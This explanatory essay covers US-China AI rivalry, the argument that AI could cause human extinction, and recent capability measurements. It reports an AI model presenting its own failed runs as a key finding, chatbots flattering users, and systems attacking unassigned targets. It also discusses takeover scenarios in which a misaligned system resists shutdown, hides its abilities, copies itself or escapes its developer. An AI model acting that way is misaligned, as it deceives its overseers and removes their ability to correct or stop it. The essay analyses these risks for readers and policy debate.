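The American and Chinese governments are most involved in the companies' competition when it comes to chips. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run the most capable models, and the United States restricts which ones China can buy. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, in exchange for a 25% fee. In September 2026, the licensed chips were still not reaching China, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

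Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

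Washington is treating chips partly as a security matter and partly as an export. It lets China buy second-best chips for a 25% fee, and it probably would not have offered the Soviet Union missile parts on those terms. But denying China the best chips also limits what its armed forces can do, whatever Washington's motive, and the Chinese government has to plan for that.

The gap between models looks much smaller than the gap in chips. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

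An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gives a similar picture. It scored Kimi at 55 in October, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three leading American models at 53, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. American companies have released newer models since. Such tests also cover only publicly available models, and they don't measure how well an army fights.

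People can cite chips to argue that the United States is far ahead, or Kimi to argue that China has nearly caught up. CEPA warns that with so many statistics available, "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". Its own review of the data found mixed results but pointed to an American lead.

The choice to publish weights suggests commercial competition more than an arms race. States in an arms race try to keep their best designs secret, but American companies and the American military can download the Chinese model Kimi. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), the Chinese commentator Zhou Li presents low prices and open weights as a challenge to the business model of closed American companies. That is a plan for winning customers, though a government could also gain influence abroad if other countries came to depend on its companies' models.

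### Whether the two governments want the same thing

Competitors in a race try to reach the same goal. American officials talk about dominance, supremacy and, lately, "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that last term to mean AI in general, so its use does not show that the government is trying to build a system far more intelligent than people. Several American companies say they are trying to build one.

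Chinese writers often emphasise industry instead. In *Hongqi Wengao*, a Communist Party journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) argued that global competition was moving from model size towards practical use, where China's factories, electricity and data give it an advantage. Yang wanted China to stop copying the West's "brute-force" reliance on computing power and develop AI more cheaply. Zhou describes China as giving equal weight to development and governance.

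These differences don't show that the two countries are running separate races. Yang also wrote that China must move from following to leading, and acknowledged that it still depended on others for high-end training chips. That dependence gives China good reason to say that chips are not everything. Both governments want their own companies to lead and their own armed forces to use AI, even if they disagree about which uses matter most.

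Each side also describes itself as responding to the other. Bessent said that keeping American companies in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared losing the race. They expected more American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Both governments would call their own steps defensive in a security dilemma, but they would also do so if they were competing for advantage and wanted a respectable reason. Their statements alone are not enough to tell which is happening.

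### Whether cooperation disproves a race

Some people argue that countries can't be in an arms race if they are cooperating on safety. In 2026 the United States and China cooperated more than the popular story would lead a reader to expect:

- **May, Beijing:** Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
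- **September, Washington:** they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).
- **November, Shenzhen:** they agreed, by Bessent's account, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

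Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Rivals can cooperate and still be in an arms race, as the United States and the Soviet Union were during the Cold War. They set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms in 1972, but kept building weapons. Rivals in an arms race have more reason than most to talk, because they have the most to lose from an accident or a false alarm. Cooperation can also end a race for a time, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for battleships by limiting how many ships each country could have. The Chinese and American incident channel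 is more like the hotline, since it helps the two governments manage a crisis without limiting what either can build.

The promise about military decisions could restrict weapons, but Bessent described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A general who orders an offensive would satisfy the second, narrower version even if every drone then chose its own targets. That version would not have prevented a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

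In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

The British government wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

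1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the compact's four provisions limits military spending or the number of autonomous weapons, so countries could adopt all of them and continue an arms race. It is also still a proposal, made by a country other than the two main rivals, and Trump's position at Shenzhen suggests that American support will be hard to get. The compact is better evidence that a government fears losing control of AI than that the great powers have stopped competing over it.

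Some of the same fears have appeared in official Chinese writing. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that armies are deploying autonomous weapons faster, that automated command systems leave less time for decisions, and that a software error could quickly escalate a conflict. Qiushi's website republished the passage on 27 November. Not every Party writer shares these fears; in June, Yang had dismissed the panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding of the technology.

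A shared fear of extinction could give both governments a reason to slow down. But Qing Yuan also blames "certain countries", an obvious reference to the United States, for treating AI as a security issue, restricting exports and forming exclusive clubs. The essay says this has eroded trust between major powers and held back cooperation on military AI. American officials, in contrast, worry that restraint would let China catch up. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both governments can therefore believe that uncontrolled AI is dangerous and still think the other should concede first.

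## The argument that AI could cause human extinction

The dystopian narrative ends in human extinction. Researchers who take that outcome seriously base their concern on a multi-step argument rather than on films. Readers can accept some of the steps and reject others.

### Extinction and other disasters

Headlines often merge human extinction with other disasters. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which people could survive.

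| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everyone dies | A disease that leaves no survivors |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects | A worldwide dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or stop an AI system | A program that keeps copying itself to new servers |
| Mass death | Huge numbers die, but humanity recovers | An engineered pandemic that kills a billion people |

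An AI that obeyed every instruction could still lead to mass death if a terrorist used it to design a virus. The dictatorship in the table would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

Specialists also use the terms loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio seemed to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. They prefer to use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, also include any risk morally comparable to extinction. A wider definition covers more outcomes, so it leads to higher probability estimates.

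### Four premises

Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes from AI to extinction. On one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for example by creating a deadly pathogen. On the other, which gets more attention in the literature, a very capable system pursues goals that clash with human survival. The argument for this second route has four premises:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves.
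2. Such a system may pursue goals that conflict with human survival.
3. People may fail to notice or correct this in time.
4. The system could acquire the means to kill or disempower everyone.

If all four are true, AI could end humanity, though it might not. Anyone who firmly rejects any of them can dismiss this route to extinction but would still have to consider misuse.

An AI system's goals may conflict with people's partly because people find it hard to say exactly what they want. Swoboda and colleagues use the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. A developer who made a similar mistake would normally switch the system off and try again. But because of instrumental convergence, a capable system would have reason to resist a shutdown or a change of goal.

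### Indifference instead of malice

None of the premises requires an AI to hate people or be conscious. MIRI's *The Problem* explains this with Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. It takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win, and it has no feelings about them. MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it has desires or emotions.

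A superintelligent system with such a goal could kill people without any ill will. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. The system might use up the air, water or sunlight that people depend on, or kill them because they could build a rival system. Its factories might also release so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable.

Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that the media still imagine AI disasters as science fiction, which he calls the "Skynet fallacy". Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, considers an alignment failure much more likely than a machine with malign intentions. MIRI would agree with him on this, but they differ over what an alignment failure would look like. Butterick thinks stories of rogue AIs designing viruses mainly express fear and do little to help with making policy.

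### The case from Yudkowsky and Soares

The most forceful version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *The Problem* makes much the same case more briefly. Both start from the fact that developers train modern AI instead of writing its rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and nobody can yet identify a goal by inspecting those numbers.

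Training an AI system to achieve one result may also produce a system that pursues something else. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving descendants, and it left people with a taste for sugar and fat, which used to be a good guide to nourishing food. Once people could make junk food, they followed the taste even when it harmed their health. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly odd preferences, which its developers would discover only when it had the power to satisfy them.

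Testing may not reveal that a system is misaligned. A misaligned system that is too weak to take over has good reason to behave well, as does a well-aligned one. The two would behave differently only once a takeover became possible, when a mistake could be fatal. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here they might get only one attempt.

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. The book includes a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and spreads a disease. The story is an illustration, as the book does not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. Similarly, a chess player who faces Stockfish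 can safely predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. Their point about testing is the hardest to answer, and it doesn't depend on any particular scenario involving viruses or factories. But a figure of 90% is justified only if each premise is close to certain. The argument would justify concern even if the premises were much less certain.

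### Can anyone build superintelligence?

Some critics think the idea is confused. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do, but *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers contest the meaning of both "intelligence" and "generality". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The term covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and translate text, and these have little in common.

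Believers in the risk can restate the premise without the disputed words. It would be enough for some system, or group of systems, to beat people at planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering. But Bender's objection still weakens some of MIRI's evidence. MIRI points out that programs for the board game Go went from losing to every professional to beating them all within a year, and it expects other skills to follow. A game has a clear winner, so a program can play millions of times and learn from each result. Few problems in business or war give that kind of feedback.

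Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on AI taking over AI research, which is partly open-ended. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether frontier agents could do such research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

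Those were first results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models. If the agents improve slowly, superintelligence will take longer to arrive and people will have more time to prepare. Slow progress would not make superintelligence impossible, though. MIRI argues that human ability is not a natural limit. The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, but a developer can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips. That is a good reason to expect superhuman AI eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect it within a few years.

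### Would its goals conflict with human survival?

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the Spanish newspaper El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make this objection more formally, arguing that "intelligence" has two senses in warnings about AI. In their view, a system that can outthink people about everything should be able to reflect on its own goals, yet the warnings rely on the assumption that it will pursue a foolish goal with great skill.

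The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes very well without caring about them. MIRI similarly argues that a system can pass an ethics test without sharing the values of the people who set it. Reflecting on a goal also does not guarantee that a system will replace it with a kinder one.

A better objection is that developers influence which goals a model acquires. MIRI compares the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose. But companies train their models on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, which should make some goals far more likely than others. Even natural selection partly succeeded in instilling goals that it favoured, since most people want to stay alive and look after their children.

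MIRI replies that training on human approval teaches a system to produce what people will rate highly, which is why chatbots flatter their users. It also says the method fails when people cannot understand the work they are rating. Training probably brings a system's goals closer to human ones, but nobody knows how close they would have to be for people to survive. Tests of current models provide some evidence, though none of those models is a superintelligence. It is therefore hard to reject the premise that a superintelligence's goals "may" conflict with human survival, but MIRI has not proved its claim that they very likely will.

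Some optimists argue that people could survive even if the goals did conflict, because the system would gain from trading with them. The economist David Ricardo showed that someone who is better at everything can still benefit from trade with someone less able. MIRI answers that the system would trade only while it gained more that way than by taking what people have. Once cars replaced most working horses, people did not keep the ones they no longer needed.

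### Would people notice in time?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two arguments that people would be able to prevent a catastrophe. They also reconstruct a third, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but it concerns the effects of the warning rather than its truth. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but they set out the opposing arguments carefully.

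According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as greed, carelessness or poor regulation. Governments have good reasons to tackle those failings anyway. If they do, they have little need to spend much studying takeovers by superintelligent machines.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that somebody may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most. They also suggest that careful researchers working separately could make discoveries that are dangerous only when combined. A defender could call the failure to coordinate another human failing, but then every technological accident would count as one, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. For example, leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about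 the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong.

The argument from human frailty is about how to direct effort, so it does little to show that the risk is small. If people are as careless as the argument assumes, they are also less likely to notice a dangerous system.

According to the checkpoints argument, AI could destroy people only if they first made several bad choices. They would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give the AI access to terrible weapons and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a computer that could cause doomsday was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he later spoke of AI as an existential risk himself.

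Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are unreliable, because it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to many places. This reply depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. A system that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work would probably be good at these things, but that doesn't mean it would succeed at all of them against people trying to stop it.

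They place more hope in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. To stop at that point, people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, but new abilities sometimes surprise developers. Rivals would also have to agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. Attitudes have since shifted a little. Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow down. Companies would still find it hard to slow down while their competitors continued.

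The strength of the argument depends a lot on how quickly AI passes through the range of human ability. In a discussion of *The problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought the case for a takeover would be substantially complicated if AI took a handful of years to go from competing with professionals to surpassing them. During those years people could study the systems, learn from accidents and use some AIs to check others. MIRI distrusts that last idea because the AIs doing the checking might be misaligned too, but people would still be better off with several years of warning than with several days.

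### Could it kill everyone?

Killing every human is much harder than killing most of them. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, many of them in remote places. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate climate change. They concluded that this would be extremely difficult, though they could not rule it out for pathogens or climate change. An AI system would also have to keep running afterwards without people to operate power stations and replace broken parts.

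Blake Richards and three co-authors made the same point about dependence in the magazine Noema in 2023, arguing that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people as much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. This argument holds only until robots can do the maintenance. A system could wait for that, or encourage it by making itself useful. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could win, and to prepare several attacks at once.

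The premise also covers outcomes short of extinction, because its wording is "kill or disempower". A system that controlled most of the world's energy, weapons and factories could disempower humanity without reaching every remote village. The objections about survivors therefore count strongly against sudden extinction, but less against permanent disempowerment. Someone who drops the extinction claim and defends only the disempowerment claim should acknowledge that they are now arguing about existential catastrophe, which is a broader idea than human extinction.

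### The missing quadrant

Kapoor and colleagues object to the assumption, common to many warnings and promises about AI, that a sufficiently clever system can overcome any obstacle. They chart views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They call the view that superintelligence will overcome the bottlenecks "technological determinism", and note that both company heads and some of the industry's strongest critics hold it. People with the opposite view treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them.

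They think too few people take both things seriously. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. Their example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. For safety, they want many defences in addition to alignment, above all measures to make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected.

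*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objected to treating AI as a separate species. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but as tools that people adopted.

The regulatory bottlenecks in their medical example slow down people who follow the rules. A regulator can delay a new drug for years, but a person or system that wanted to release a pathogen would not seek approval. Physical bottlenecks slow everyone, because experiments take time and factories need materials. The position is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight than to doubt that it could do great harm. Unlike MIRI's position, it also offers measures that would help against human attackers even if no superintelligence ever appeared, such as better disease surveillance and more secure computers.

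### Slow catastrophe

In most versions of the argument, extinction comes suddenly, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, has described a catastrophe that builds up from smaller harms. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, her "Perfect Storm" scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations. Each makes society less able to cope with the others, until a crisis that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

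Jan Kulveit and colleagues call a similar process "gradual disempowerment". In their scenario, companies replace workers and then managers with AI, people spend more of their time on AI-generated culture, and governments depend less on their citizens. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, even though no machine seizes power. This version of the argument doesn't require a superintelligence that turns on its makers, so several of the objections above do little to weaken it.

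In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that people would let this happen so quietly. He argues that both scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, new laws or revolt. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, agricultural labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

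Jedlička is probably right that the path would not be smooth. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that governments with AI-enhanced security forces could suppress a revolt. Jedlička also accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that an AI could attempt a takeover whatever the public did. A slow catastrophe would give people more chances to change course, but it might never produce an event alarming enough to make them do so.

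### Two public statements

The best-known endorsement of the extinction argument is Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported on 30 May. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, who led the companies building the most advanced models. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, but *Statement on AI extinction*, a forum post from the time, noted that none from Meta had. The statement does not say how likely extinction is or what anyone should do about it, which made it easier for people who disagree on both to sign.

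A later statement calls for a much stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition.

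Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories again. Other signatories include Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are not on the list.

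Supporters disagree about what the prohibition would stop. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* argues that any reasonable version would not substantially affect AI development, because it would forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. Such a narrow rule would be hard to apply if, as MIRI worries, nobody can tell in advance which action will create one.

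Warnings became more urgent in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports that Coxon complained the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

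World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations later that month. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical measures. Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies*, which asked for immediate limits on AI that improves itself.

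Coxon gave up a job to speak out, which is some evidence of sincerity. Company heads have more mixed motives, since a warning about their product's power can also advertise the product. Either way, the signatures don't show what researchers as a whole believe, because they record only agreement.

### What surveys of experts found

Surveys can include the people who would never sign. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In late 2023 they received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those they had contacted. They put the question about extinction in three ways, each to a different group:

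| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. All three questions asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, so headlines that report a 5% chance of "extinction" overstate what the researchers were asked.

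The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, probably because mentioning control brought a particular danger to mind. This suggests that many respondents were estimating on the spot rather than reporting a figure they had already worked out.

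The low response rate adds to the doubt. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, or they may have been too busy working on it to respond. AI researchers are also not necessarily experts on extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas in the argument.

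Skilled forecasters gave lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debated for months. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The debate did little to narrow the gap between them. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within a few years, so their record may not carry over to a question about human extinction. All of these surveys took place before the events of 2026, which may have changed many people's views.

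### What a probability of doom means

People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)". It is a degree of belief, like a doctor's guess about an unfamiliar disease. Nobody can calculate it as a frequency, because there are no known cases of a civilisation building superintelligence. If someone says 10% and humanity survives, nobody will be able to tell whether the estimate was right.

Two such estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event, period and conditions. MIRI's figure of more than 90% applies only if governments do not intervene aggressively. Hinton has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, but in April 2024 he put the existential threat above 50%. He explained that the higher figure was his own view, while a lower one took account of less worried colleagues. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's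 work on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that the risk was probably between 10% and 90%.

Estimates become more informative when people show how they reached them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had come true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI: 65%.
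- There are strong incentives to build it: 80%.
- It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5%. If each were ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the result would be almost 13%. Small disagreements about each step can therefore more than double the result. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

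Yudkowsky objects to estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, because people tend to give each step too low a probability, and the product shrinks as steps are added. He also points out that a catastrophe might not need every step. A critic can reply that telling one vivid story without dividing it into steps makes people overestimate the risk, because they overlook how many things have to go wrong. Listing the steps at least shows where two people disagree. Both may put the risk at 2%, one because they doubt that AI can be built soon and the other because they doubt that it could overpower humanity, but different evidence would change their minds.

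Even a low probability of extinction can matter for policy. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, and governments spend a good deal to prevent much smaller disasters. To judge whether a treaty, better testing or stronger public-health systems would reduce the risk most, a government also needs to know which of the premises is most likely to be true and which it can change.

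## What present AI systems show about the extinction argument

Supporters of the extinction argument long had to rely on analogies with natural selection and chess programs. By the end of 2026, they and their critics could also study AI systems that complete long software tasks, break into simulated networks and sometimes attack targets nobody gave them. None of these systems is a superintelligence, so even the best evidence about them is only partly relevant to the argument's four premises.

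Some of the evidence comes from real-world cases in which an AI system did something its operators had not planned. Much more comes from tests in which researchers give a model a hard goal, often with its safeguards off, to find out what it can do. These tests don't show how often the model would do the same in ordinary use. Forecasts about more powerful systems are extrapolations, even when they start from good data.

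### How long a task AI can finish

The premise that people will build AI far more capable than themselves is the easiest to study, because researchers can track how fast capability grows. The best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on each of these tasks.

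METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. For a task that takes a person t hours, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. If h were 27 hours and b were 1, a model would finish 90% of three-hour tasks but only 25% of 81-hour tasks.

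In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, though nobody has measured a horizon anywhere near that long.

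The 27-hour figure describes how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The person in the comparison is also more like a new contractor than an experienced employee who already knows the project. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the tasks take a person about a working week, a loose description of 27 hours.

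The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

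Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult than those that take two minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but the best models passed that range some time ago.

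### Work that is harder to mark

METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead tested AI systems on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

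In October the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models in November, including newer ones from both companies. None met Epoch's employee standard, although Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

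A manager would reject or revise work that met 82% of the requirements, so such work counts as a failure. But the standard is demanding, and the models are getting closer to meeting it. Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is very fast progress on paid work outside software, but the best model still fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects.

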